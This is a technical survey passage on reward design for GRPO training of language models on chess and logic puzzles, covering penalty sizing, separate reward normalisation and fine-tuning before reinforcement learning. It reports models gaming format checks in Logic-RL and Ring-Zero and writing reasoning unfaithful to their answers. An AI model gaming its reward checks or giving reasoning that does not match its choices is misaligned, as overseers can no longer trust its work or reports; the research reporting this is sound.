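A positive advantage for a loss is sometimes appropriate. In a group without wins, any penalty above 1 produces one, and legality is the only useful thing the model can learn from that group. Even with P = 10, the update reinforces wins about six times as strongly as losses. The larger problem is that the difference in advantage between winning and losing, shown in the last column, falls by two thirds as the penalty grows from 2 to 10.

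*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version of this. As one reward in a group of n goes towards minus infinity, its advantage approaches −√(n − 1) and every other advantage approaches 1/√(n − 1), so the differences among the other rollouts disappear. In a group of eight, the illegal move's advantage can never go below −2.65, so raising the penalty from 10 to 100 would barely increase how strongly GRPO discourages it.

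The effect occurs only in groups that contain an illegal move. If 5% of games end in an illegal move, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one such game. If 1% do, only about 8% of groups are affected. An oversized penalty therefore does the most harm early in training, when illegal moves are most common.

### Why legality helps when every game is lost

When all eight games in a group are lost and score −1, every advantage is 0, but a legality signal can still tell the games apart. Let O be the outcome, set to −1 for every game that isn't won (including those that end in an illegal move), and let F be 1 if the model played legally and 0 if it didn't. With a weight b on legality, the reward is R = O + bF, and its variance within the group is

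Var(R) = Var(O) + b² Var(F) + 2b Cov(O, F)

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses this decomposition to explain when an extra signal helps. If no game in the group is won, Var(O) and the covariance are both 0, which leaves b² Var(F). The group therefore still provides a training signal as long as some games are legal and others aren't.

If five of the eight games are legal losses and three end in illegal moves, each legal game gets an advantage of +0.77 and each illegal one gets −1.29. The value of b doesn't matter because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a general formula for any reward with two values. If n₊ rollouts get the higher value and n₋ get the lower, the advantages depend only on these counts and equal √(n₋/n₊) and −√(n₊/n₋), respectively.

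When every game in a group is lost, a legality weight of 0.1 has exactly the same effect on training as a weight of 10. The larger weight matters only in groups that also contain wins, where it outweighs the difference between winning and losing. This is the main argument for keeping the legality reward small.

The formula's drawback is that it gives rare successes very large advantages. If only one of eight outputs is a legal move, that output gets an advantage of +2.65 even if the model guessed the move, and the update then reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

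The added signal goes silent in several situations:

- **Every rollout agrees on legality.** Var(F) is 0 if all eight games are legal or all eight are illegal. A model that reliably copies from a list of legal moves therefore gets nothing from a legality reward, however large.
- **The weight is tiny.** Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) points out that when rewards barely differ, this constant dominates and the advantages shrink towards 0. If the standard deviation equals the constant, they are half their normal size.
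- **The two signals cancel.** Suppose a lenient parser finds the best move in four untagged answers, while the other four have correct tags but wrong moves. If F now stands for correct format and b = 1, every answer scores 1 and every advantage is 0. A weight of 0.5 would break the tie in favour of the best moves.

Li and Shi note that the outcome is also uninformative late in training, when every rollout succeeds. In a game that allows retries after illegal moves, a legality signal could still distinguish a win with no illegal moves from one that needed a retry.

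The same decomposition can be used to measure how far a penalty overshoots. In the group with three wins, four losses and one illegal move, Var(O) is 0.94, Var(F) is 0.11 and the covariance is 0.09. A penalty of 2 corresponds to b = 1, and a penalty of 10 corresponds to b = 9.

| Penalty | Var(O) | b² Var(F) | 2b Cov(O, F) | Var(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 8.86 | 1.69 | 11.48 |

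Legality alone accounts for 9% of the variance with the smaller penalty and 77% with the larger one. A trainer can log these terms during a run and reduce b when legality starts to dominate. *Decomposer* (2026), a study of models that turn music into programs, warns that in any summed reward, the part with the highest variance can dominate the advantage even if the trainer meant several parts to count.

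### Clipping the penalty

The simplest way to fix an oversized penalty is to make it smaller. If several penalties add up, a trainer can instead clip the total at a floor. A floor of −2 raises a reward of −10 to −2, which gives the same advantages as in the P = 2 row.

Reward clipping has to happen before GRPO calculates the mean and standard deviation. Limiting the advantages to between −2 and +2 afterwards would change the illegal move's advantage from −2.55 to −2 but leave the losing games at +0.11. If losses score −1, a floor of −1 would also violate the ordering condition, because illegal moves and lost games would get the same reward.

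A minimum reward can weaken a format penalty. The reward for mathematics problems in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.5 if the answer lacks the required box, then raises any negative total to 0. An unboxed answer with partial credit of 0.5 or less therefore scores 0, the same as a worthless answer in a box, so the penalty can't distinguish between these weak answers.

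Li and colleagues propose a smooth kind of clipping. They measure each reward's distance u from a reference point that outliers barely affect, and replace it with

u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

which stays close to u when u is small and never exceeds κ in size. They also show why a better reference point isn't enough by itself. In the P = 10 group, using the median (−1) instead of the mean brings the losses down to 0, but if the scale still includes the penalty in full, the gap between winning and losing stays at 0.59. Applying the formula with κ = 2 raises the gap to about 1.28. (The median is a simplification here, because their own reference is more elaborate.)

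Their full method improved results in mathematics, summarisation and tool use, but they didn't test it on games. It is also designed for rewards with accidental outliers, whereas trainers set a legality penalty deliberately, so most can choose a better value for it.

### Normalising each reward separately

Another approach is to normalise the rewards before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, call their version Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It works in three steps:

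1. Calculate the usual GRPO advantage for each reward by itself.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
3. Normalise the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO addresses a loss of information in ordinary GRPO, which sums the rewards before normalising them. Suppose there are two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the rollouts' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives the same advantages, although the better rollout now earns both rewards. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1.) GDPO normalises each reward separately, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, before the batch step. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves more generally that summing first gives different mixtures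 of rewards the same advantage if their totals match, while separate normalisation usually gives them different advantages.

GDPO doesn't always get a signal from rollouts whose rewards have the same total. Liu, Dong and colleagues say it can do so for three rollouts that each total 1, for example with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one test and (0, 0, 1) on the other. But the normalised rewards on those two tests are opposites, so with equal weights they add up to 0 for every rollout, as they do for the tagged and untagged chess answers above.

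For the group of eight games, separate normalisation solves the problem of the penalty's size. If the illegal game has an outcome of 0 and outcome and legality have equal weights, a win gets +1.59, a loss −0.57 and the illegal move −2.51, whether the penalty is 2 or 10. The weights still have to be chosen, though. If legality has more than about 2.5 times the weight of the outcome, losses get positive values again.

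Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model writes structured requests to other programs. The format reward was 0 or 1 and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. The results are averages over five runs with Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
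| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO was more accurate, but by less than three points for the smaller model and less than two for the larger one. *LightningRL* (2026), which rewards a different kind of language model for both accuracy and speed, found that removing separate normalisation made training noisier and slower and lowered the best result. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still combines the rewards into one number before each update, so conflicting goals can interfere with each other.

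Separate normalisation is risky for format rewards because it puts trivial rewards on the same scale as important ones. If seven of eight answers have perfect tags and one has a stray space, the format part of that answer's advantage is −2.65, as large as it would be for an illegal move. A trainer who uses GDPO on a game should probably give cosmetic checks a low weight or have the parser fix these errors.

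### Leaving out the standard deviation

The last remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") does this, and *ToTRL* does something close, subtracting the average of the other rollouts. In the group of eight games, the advantages become +1.38, −0.63 and −1.63 with a penalty of 2, and +2.38, +0.38 and −8.63 with a penalty of 10. The gap between winning and losing is now 2 in both cases.

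But lost games still get a positive advantage when the penalty exceeds 7, because the penalty lowers the mean as before. The illegal move also gets a much larger negative advantage, which grows without limit as the penalty increases. Trainers often cap the overall size of an update, as Zhang and colleagues do. When the cap applies, it shrinks the whole update, including the difference between winning and losing, so part of the original problem can return.

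Skipping the division by the standard deviation also weakens the signal from lopsided groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for rewards with two values, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation with the division, and to its square without it. A group with one legal move in eight therefore gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, but 44% without the division. The lower weight slows learning of the rules early in training, when legal moves are rare.

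This may help explain the 0% in the table for tool calling. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward. A group whose answers differ only in format gets full-size advantages with the division, but without it those advantages stay small compared with the ones for differences in correctness. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to instability, though.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also do harm. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for being different. The division changed an answer's share of the final mix by up to 0.19, so the study leaves it out. A legality reward doesn't depend on the other rollouts, but adding a bonus for trying varied moves would create this problem.

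For a first run with plain GRPO, where wins score +1 and losses −1, a penalty between about 1.5 and 2 is reasonable. It meets the ordering condition with some margin, keeps most of the gap between winning and losing, and needs no change to the algorithm. GDPO becomes more attractive when several rewards have very different ranges, though none of these studies compared the remedies on a game.

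## Rewarding format, legality and move quality in chess

Liu and colleagues, who built the ChessArena platform, trained a chess model with separate rewards for format, legality and strong moves, and they describe what happened when they left some of these out. They began with Qwen3-8B, the small open model that rarely made a legal move without a list of legal moves. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it in two stages of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Stage 1 used about 12,300 examples of chess discussion and board exercises, such as turning a game record into a FEN line. Stage 2 used about 21,900 answers from stronger language models, all ending in one of Stockfish's top three moves. In 652 of those answers, the stronger model first failed to give a legal move and then corrected itself.

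They then ran GRPO on single moves from 56,000 Lichess positions. The reward was

R = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × legality + 0.6 × top move

Each part of the reward is 1 or 0, and any of Stockfish's top three moves counts as a top move. A malformed output therefore scores 0, an illegal move 0.1, a legal move outside the top three 0.4, and a top move 1. This is equivalent, by the algebra in the previous section, to a gated reward of 1 for a top move and 0 for any other legal move, with penalties of 0.5 for an illegal move and about 0.67 for a malformed output.

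### Leaving out the format or legality reward

Liu and colleagues tried three sets of reward weights on the same fine-tuned model. The table shows the advantages each set would give under the standard GRPO formula for an invented group of eight rollouts with one top move, four other legal moves, two illegal moves and one malformed output.

| Weights | Top move | Other legal move | Illegal move | Malformed | Reported result |
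|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top move 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | collapsed |
| Legality 0.2, top move 0.8 | +2.52 | −0.08 | −0.73 | −0.73 | fluctuated |
| Format 0.1, legality 0.3, top move 0.6 | +2.23 | +0.17 | −0.86 | −1.20 | stable |

With only the top-move reward, the model's outputs quickly became much less varied and then erratic. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because too few rollouts earned any reward. With weights of 0.2 for legality and 0.8 for top moves, average reward and answer length fluctuated without a clear trend. With all three parts of the reward, both rose steadily, and the trained model played best.

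The advantages suggest that a legality reward could help, because the top-move reward alone discourages an ordinary legal move as much as an unreadable answer and provides no signal in a group without a top move.

But this comparison is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues call the runs preliminary, describe them only in words, and report no repeats. The stable setting also differs from the fluctuating one by both adding a format reward and raising the legality weight from a quarter to half of the top-move weight, so either change could explain the difference in stability.

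It is also unclear how often the weights mattered. When all eight rollouts are legal, the three settings give identical advantages, because the rewards then differ only between top moves and the rest. Liu and colleagues' example prompt from reinforcement learning lists the legal moves, and the fine-tuned model made legal moves 96.9% of the time when given such a list. At that rate, all eight outputs would be valid in 78% of groups. The real share was probably lower, because sampled outputs vary more in training than in testing.

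The top-move reward wasn't obviously sparse either. When given a list, the fine-tuned model chose a top move 23.4% of the time, so only about 12% of groups would lack one if all positions were equally hard. But positions vary in difficulty. Liu and colleagues selected the 1,000 test positions partly by difficulty, and in 598 of them even the finished model never found a top move in eight tries. Some of the difference between the three runs may also be chance, as it was between Rombach and colleagues' runs with identical rewards.

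### What the three-part reward achieved

Liu and colleagues tested their models on the 1,000 positions with and without a list of legal moves. The last row shows a different reward, based on the rank of each move.

| Model | Legal, with list | Top move, with list | Legal, no list | Top move, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 100% | 14.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 96.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
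| After SFT | 96.9% | 23.4% | 66.3% | 13.3% |
| SFT, then three-part reward | 92.9% | 40.2% | 87.6% | 20.2% |
| SFT, then rank reward | 90.3% | 12.7% | 84.0% | 10.8% |

With a list, the three-part reward greatly increased the share of top moves, but the legal rate fell by four percentage points despite the legality reward. The fall may be due to the test positions. Liu and colleagues selected them by how often the finished model found a top move, so the set may contain unusually many positions where that model goes wrong. In full games with a list, 99.6% of the finished model's attempts were legal, compared with 95.5% after SFT alone.

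Without a list, the legal rate rose from 66.3% to 87.6%, but the model became only slightly better at working out which moves are legal. In a separate test of 200 questions, each of which required it to list every legal move of one piece, the share of its listed moves that were legal rose from 51.9% to 52.6%, and the share of the legal moves that it listed rose from 45.3% to 50.1%. The model may have learned to prefer moves that are easy to recognize as legal, since the legality reward is the same for every legal move.

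Qwen3-8B's ChessArena rating rose from 1335 to 1612 with supervised fine-tuning and to 1776 with reinforcement learning, while the random player was rated 1524. The 1776 rating is uncertain because it is based on only 16 games, and its 95% interval runs from 1593 to 1959.

### Rewarding every move by its rank

The rank reward grades all legal moves. For a move ranked r-th of L legal moves, it is

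R = 1 − r/L + 0.1 × format

In a position with 30 legal moves, the best move earns 0.97 for quality and the worst earns 0. The formula doesn't cover illegal moves, which presumably also earn 0 for quality. Liu and colleagues write that the format reward applies to "valid moves". If that means only legal moves, the worst legal move scores 0.1 more than an illegal one. If it means any correctly formatted answer, as in the three-part reward, the worst legal move scores the same as an illegal one, and the ordering condition from the previous section fails. The three-part reward puts every legal move at least 0.3 above every illegal one.

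This narrow gap probably did little harm. A legal move picked at random from 30 earns about 0.48 for quality, so on average the reward still clearly favoured legal moves. The resulting rates of legal moves were within four points of those from the three-part reward.

Move quality was a much bigger problem. With a list, the model chose top moves 12.7% of the time, less often than either the random player or the same model before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues also compare the estimated chance of winning after each move with the average over all legal moves in the position, counting an illegal move as 0. If they count every invalid output as 0, the rank-trained model's moves were 0.1% worse than average after excluding those outputs. The moves of the model with the three-part reward were 52% better.

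Liu and colleagues suggest that a model benefits only from learning the few best moves, and that ranking all the moves may keep it from searching for the best. Going from the fourth-best of 30 moves to the best does add only 0.1 to the rank reward, compared with 0.6 to the three-part reward. However, any model that had learned from the rank reward would choose better moves than a random player, and this one didn't, so the problem looks more like a failed training run than a badly chosen goal. Training on only 10,000 positions could explain a smaller gain, but not why the model got worse than it was before training.

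Rank rewards have worked elsewhere. Hwang and colleagues compared one with a reward based on the estimated chance of winning, and both led to similar final puzzle scores. (As printed, their formula gives the best move 0 and the worst move 1, which is presumably a slip.)

Frisoni and colleagues instead left move quality out of the reward. In *Mixture of Masters*, a legal move scores 1 and a malformed one −1. An illegal move scores between −1 and 0, depending on how closely its text resembles the nearest legal move. This partial credit lets GRPO learn from a group in which every move is illegal. But moves with similar text can be very different on the board. In the mating position from the first section, Qh8 differs from the legal Qh6 by one character, although the queen can't reach h8. Because every legal move scores the same, the model has to learn to play well through other training. Legality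 can also be trained first. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, some of the runs for finding the best move start from a model already trained to make legal ones.

### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues report that without Stage 1 of SFT, their model produced no valid rollouts during reinforcement learning. They support this with a table comparing SFT recipes, but the table appears to describe the models before reinforcement learning. With a list, the full recipe scores 98% legal moves and 22% top moves in this table, which is close to the results after SFT and far from the 40.2% top moves after reinforcement learning. Without a list, it scores 57% legal moves and 30% top moves, which matches neither the main results after SFT (66.3% and 13.3%) nor those after reinforcement learning.

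In the same table, the model without Stage 1 made legal moves 98% of the time with a list and 51% without one. Even at 51%, almost every group of eight would contain a legal move, so a complete lack of valid rollouts is surprising. One possible reason is that the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, was 1.0 in training and 0.2 in testing. The table does show that adding Stage 1 raised the legal rate without a list by six points.

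SFT as a whole clearly helped. Without a list of legal moves, the untrained model would often have produced groups with no legal move. SFT raised the legal-move rate to 66.3%, at which almost every group would contain a legal move if all positions were equally hard.

SFT can also make a format reward redundant. After SFT, Kshirsagar's model used the required format in every test answer, so a format reward would have given almost all its answers the same score, even though most of its moves were still illegal.

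### Sparse and dense rewards on puzzles

Hwang and colleagues had no separate legality reward, because their prompts listed the legal moves. Their total reward was

R = move reward + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × language

where the language reward is for answering in English. The move reward is one of the two versions from the first section: a sparse one, which pays only for the puzzle's best move, or a dense one, the estimated chance of winning. The network that makes this estimate solves 95.4% of Lichess puzzles by itself. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B in 150 updates, using each of the roughly 19,200 positions once.

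The sparse reward failed completely with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B. The dense reward generally did better and also beat SFT on the best moves alone. With 30 legal moves, a group of eight random picks would include the best move only 24% of the time, so a model that knows little chess rarely earns the sparse reward. With the dense reward, nearly every group contains moves that earn different rewards because they differ in quality. The top-move reward in ChessArena is also all-or-nothing, but it accepts any of three moves. At the rate the random player picks one of those three, 72% of groups would contain at least one.

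Some of the failed models ended up writing nonsense. In one example, Llama3.1-8B produces hundreds of unrelated words about sport, food and place names, and puts more of them in its answer tags instead of a single move. Qwen2.5-3B writes a few incoherent sentences, gives no move and misspells the closing tag.

This happened despite the format reward. When no rollout finds the best move, only the format and language rewards remain, and GRPO scales rewards within each group so that even a difference of 0.1 can count as much as a larger one. That should have taught the models to use the tags, unless almost every rollout failed the format check. The language reward may not have helped much, since random English words could pass a test for English. Hwang and colleagues also added a small bonus for varied outputs. When rewards don't differ within a group, this bonus still pushes the model towards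 randomness, which may have contributed to the garbled text. The dense-reward runs had the same bonus but also a steady signal from move quality. Nobody has tested this explanation. Liu and colleagues set the bonus to 0.

Even with the dense reward, all three models levelled off at solving 25–30% of puzzles. Chess models with a rating of about 1800 solve 66.5%. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move in the solution was correct.

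### Is missing chess knowledge the cause?

Hwang and colleagues think the models stopped improving because they had learned too little chess in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning can't supply what is missing. They give two main pieces of evidence besides the failure to learn without a list of legal moves:

- The models did badly on basic tests. None could update a position after a few moves. When choosing the better of two moves, the instruction-tuned versions were right 52–54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.
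- Better examples of reasoning didn't help. The researchers fine-tuned two models on about 1,000 explanations from OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning. The models then wrote much fuller analyses but levelled off at similar scores, and Llama3.1-8B did worse than before.

If missing knowledge is the cause, models that learn more chess before reinforcement learning should end up stronger. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on different kinds of chess data and then trained it with a version of GRPO on several chess tasks. In the main task, the model had to find a good move without being given a list of legal moves.

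In the table below, the "best move" data contain only a position and its best move. The "best line" data continue with the best play for both sides, four to six moves in total, and end with the change in the engine's evaluation. The "written reasoning" data are explanations by another language model, filtered by the quality of the final move. Rank runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best, and excludes illegal moves. Trivial moves are pawn moves at the edge of the board and small back-and-forth moves by a king or rook. Each cell shows the values before and after reinforcement learning.

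| SFT data | Tokens | Legal moves | Average rank | Trivial moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, main task only | 15 million | 34% → 82% | 0.63 → 0.52 | 4% → 55% |
| Best move | 15 million | 44% → 93% | 0.64 → 0.71 | 4% → 31% |
| Best line | 15 million | 48% → 85% | 0.62 → 0.63 | 2% → 64% |
| Mostly best move | 60 million | 55% → 98% | 0.62 → 0.82 | 3% → 12% |
| Mostly best line | 60 million | 52% → 93% | 0.60 → 0.75 | 3% → 25% |
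| Both mixtures in turn | 120 million | 54% → 98% | 0.58 → 0.83 | 2% → 22% |

The untrained model made legal moves 8% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the legal rate sharply after every kind of SFT, but move quality improved much more in the models that had been trained on more chess. The model trained on written reasoning reached 82% legal moves, but its average rank fell almost to the 0.5 expected from random play, and more than half of its moves were trivial.

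These results support Hwang and colleagues' view that chess knowledge is important, but they show that a model can acquire much of it after pretraining. The 1,000 explanations from o3 may have contained too little chess. Dionisopoulos and colleagues got better results from moves alone than from prose, and argue that a model can predict much of the wording in written explanations without understanding the position.

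The comparison is limited because the larger runs also had twice as many reinforcement learning examples, and the model trained on written reasoning practised only one task while the others practised four. Dionisopoulos and colleagues used different tests from Hwang and colleagues, so we can't tell from their scores whether their models would have passed 30% on Hwang and colleagues' puzzles. Their final model still did poorly in full games against o3.

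In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the role of pretraining more directly by training chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch. The models first learn to predict the moves of human games, then go through SFT on sample lines of play, and finally learn from puzzles with GRPO. The reward is 1 if every move in the solution is correct and 0 otherwise, with nothing extra for format or legality. An illegal move counts as a wrong move and ends the attempt.

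Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles after it. For a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, the rank correlation between prediction error and final puzzle score was between −0.93 and −0.99. Models with more pretraining data also improved faster. These results are the strongest evidence for the knowledge explanation, because the researchers controlled how much chess each model had seen.

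It also shows that a sparse reward can work without format or legality rewards. These models use a chess-specific vocabulary of only 81 tokens, so they have far less to learn about format than a general language model. Because they have seen so many games, they also find enough correct solutions to learn from.

The plateau at 25–30% that Hwang and colleagues reported may partly reflect short training. They made only 150 updates, whereas Shen and colleagues made 1,000 to 5,000. In Shen and colleagues' results, puzzle scores rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in computing power. On an ordinary graph, such a curve looks almost flat long before it stops rising.

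The other result is that reinforcement learning can do more than strengthen what a model already prefers. On easy puzzles it mostly did that, but on harder ones it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the model's three most likely choices. It also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. Zhang and colleagues' pruning in Verbalized Action Masking is one way to counter this, because it removes moves from the model's list when the model keeps choosing them. Shen and colleagues calculated the move probabilities over legal moves only, so their results can't show whether illegal moves became rarer.

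The results from Kshirsagar's chess model also fit the knowledge explanation. Penalizing false claims of checkmate reduced them from 28 in 100 test positions to none, but the model's agreement with the engine barely rose. Avoiding one specific error takes much less knowledge of the game than finding good moves.

### Legal moves with unreliable reasoning

A legality reward checks only the final move, so the reasoning before it can be wrong or irrelevant. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't match the chosen move. They had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rate the reasoning from 1 to 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness. For the model trained mostly on best moves, the average rating fell from 5.7 to 2.2 during reinforcement learning, although its moves became much better. For the model trained mostly on best lines, it fell only from 5.7 to 5.3.

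The share of legal moves among those mentioned in the best-move model's reasoning rose from 48% to 83%, even though the reward didn't cover them, so a rise in illegal moves doesn't explain the low ratings. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this model may have chosen a move first and then written a justification for it. The best-line data, by contrast, may have taught the model how a position develops after each move, which would make its written analysis more useful.

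In an answer that Liu and colleagues present as an example of more rigorous analysis, the model chooses to capture a rook with its queen. It assumes that a black knight must recapture, but the knight can't legally reach that square. Black's queen can, so White loses a queen for a rook. The move would still earn at least 0.4 of a possible 1 because it is legal and correctly formatted.

A model may not need written reasoning to make legal moves. Kshirsagar also trained a version that reasons in internal states instead of text. After reinforcement learning, it made legal moves 61% of the time, compared with 52% for the version with written reasoning. The hidden-reasoning version had an extra stage of training, which could account for some of the difference.

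If people need to read the model's analysis, SFT on sequences of moves looks like the better preparation. Shen and colleagues used such sequences as the model's reasoning. During reinforcement learning, their models became more likely to include the correct move among the lines they considered and to choose the best candidate they found. But the lines didn't get much deeper, and the models still did poorly on continuations of more than five moves.

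## Format rewards in puzzle training

In most puzzle training, each rollout contains a complete solution, such as a filled Sudoku grid, and receives one score. A checker can test whether the answer can be parsed, obeys the puzzle's rules, and solves the given puzzle. Researchers disagree about how much reward to give an answer that passes only the first test or the first two.

### How a model got around Logic-RL's format check

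*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. In one example, Zoey claims that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver claims that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only consistent solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A program generates the puzzles with their solutions, so answers are easy to check.

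The reward is the sum of two scores:

- **Format:** +1 if the output has the required form, −1 if it doesn't.
- **Answer:** +2 if it is completely correct, −1.5 if it is readable but wrong, and −2 if it is missing or unreadable.

A correct, well-formed output therefore earns 3, and a wrong, well-formed one earns −0.5. An output that fails the format check presumably gets the lowest score on both parts, for a total of −3, because the checker evaluates the answer only after the format passes. There is no partial credit, so one mistake in a puzzle with seven characters lowers the score as much as several.

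The model had to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags, then its conclusion inside another. Under an early version of the check, it learned many ways to avoid reasoning or misuse the tags. Xie and colleagues then tightened the rules, but they list the new ones together, so the pairing of rules with behaviors below is partly inferred.

| What the model did | Rule that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Answered directly, with no reasoning section | Each tag appears exactly once, in the right order |
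| Returned to reasoning after giving an answer | Each tag appears exactly once, in the right order |
| Guessed repeatedly without proper reasoning | One answer only, after genuine reasoning |
| Put its reasoning inside the answer tags | The conclusion is readable and easy to extract |
| Added irrelevant nonsense to the answer | The conclusion is readable and easy to extract |
| Arranged a correct answer so that the parser missed it | The conclusion is readable and easy to extract |
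| Repeated the question or wrote "thinking process here" | The reasoning section contains genuine reasoning |

Code can enforce the rule about tags by counting them. The rule about genuine reasoning is much harder to enforce, because a pattern match can reject a copied question or a stock phrase but can't detect whether a plausible paragraph is related to the answer. The paper doesn't explain how its check detected this.

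Xie and colleagues call the final reward nearly unhackable. Training with it raised average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight characters, which were not in the training data, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%. But the paper doesn't report how often each exploit occurred or test the rules one at a time, so it is unclear which rules mattered.

A much larger model, with a trillion parameters, also exploited a loose format check in *Ring-Zero* (2026). The first rule covered only the reasoning tags, and outputs quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers switched to a rule that also required answer tags, with nothing after them.

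Some format problems are easier to solve outside the reward. Xie and colleagues recommend ending the prompt with the opening reasoning tag, so that the model's output starts inside the reasoning section. They also tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which kept writing blocks of Python code that clashed with the format. Penalties didn't fully stop this, and the researchers chose a different starting model.

### What a well-formed wrong answer earns

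In *ToTRL*, a well-formed answer earns the all-or-nothing reward only if it contains every solution to the puzzle and nothing else. The alphametic EEM + EGYM = EYME, for example, has four solutions. A model that finds only three of them gets −1, the same reward as for gibberish.

*Jigsaw-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rewards format separately from correctness. An image is cut into a grid and the pieces are shuffled. A vision-language model must then say either where every piece belongs or how two of the pieces were originally placed relative to each other. The reward for the first kind of question is the fraction of positions the model gets right. For the second, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A well-formed output adds 0.5, whether or not the answer is correct.

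Suppose a model early in training makes eight attempts at a question with one right answer and no partial credit, producing one correct answer, three well-formed wrong answers and four malformed outputs. The advantages below use the standard GRPO formula to put the three rewards on a common scale, although *Logic-RL* and *ToTRL* used related algorithms.

| Output | Logic-RL: reward | Advantage | ToTRL: reward | Advantage | Jigsaw-R1: reward | Advantage |
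|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | 3 | +2.16 | 1 | +2.65 | 1.5 | +2.32 |
| Well-formed, wrong (3) | −0.5 | +0.41 | −1 | −0.38 | 0.5 | +0.26 |
| Malformed (4) | −3 | −0.84 | −1 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.77 |

Logic-RL gives a well-formed wrong answer a negative reward and Jigsaw-R1 gives it a positive one, but in this group both rewards make such answers more likely. ToTRL's reward makes them less likely. If the group had no correct answer, only the Logic-RL and Jigsaw-R1 rewards would still train the model to use the tags.

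A separate format reward no longer distinguishes between outputs once every output in a group is well-formed, so it matters mainly early in training, when it can teach the model to format its guesses correctly.

ToTRL's stronger starting model didn't need that early help. Training raised its accuracy on 6 × 6 Sudokus from 66% to 80%, or seven more puzzles out of 50. Its accuracy rose from 82% to 96% on alphametics with one solution and stayed at 96% on those with four. ToTRL didn't compare its reward with one that gives credit for finding only some of the solutions.

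Jigsaw-R1 shows that correct tags do not guarantee reasoning that supports the answer. During training, the outputs of the model InternVL2.5-2B became much shorter, and its reasoning section often contained only the final answer. Such outputs still satisfy the format reward, which checks only the tags and the form of the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept writing out its reasoning, but GPT-4.1 judged that reasoning less and less consistent with the final answer even as the answers improved.

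Reasoning may not have been worthwhile in this case. When Wang and colleagues let Qwen2.5-VL-3B answer directly, it reached 98.8% on the simplest two-piece puzzles, compared with 96.8% with reasoning. Qwen2-VL-2B reached 98.6% when answering directly and 70.3% with reasoning. The direct-answer runs had twice as many training steps, which could explain some of the difference.

### Broken constraints in Countdown

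In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a common reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else. An expression that uses a number twice is readable but breaks the rules, like an illegal move in chess. Whether it earns the 0.1 depends on the implementation.

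*See Every Block Once* (2026) gives a reward of 0.1 to any wrong expression that the parser can extract, even if it misuses the numbers. *Back on Track* (2026) gives 0.1 only if the expression uses the right numbers but misses the target. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library gives 0.1 to any wrong expression inside answer tags, but it lets the model leave numbers out.

The table applies these descriptions to a puzzle with the numbers 1, 2, 6 and 8 and the target 24.

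| Expression in the answer tags | Problem | *See Every Block Once* | *Back on Track* | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × (6 − (1 + 2)) | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
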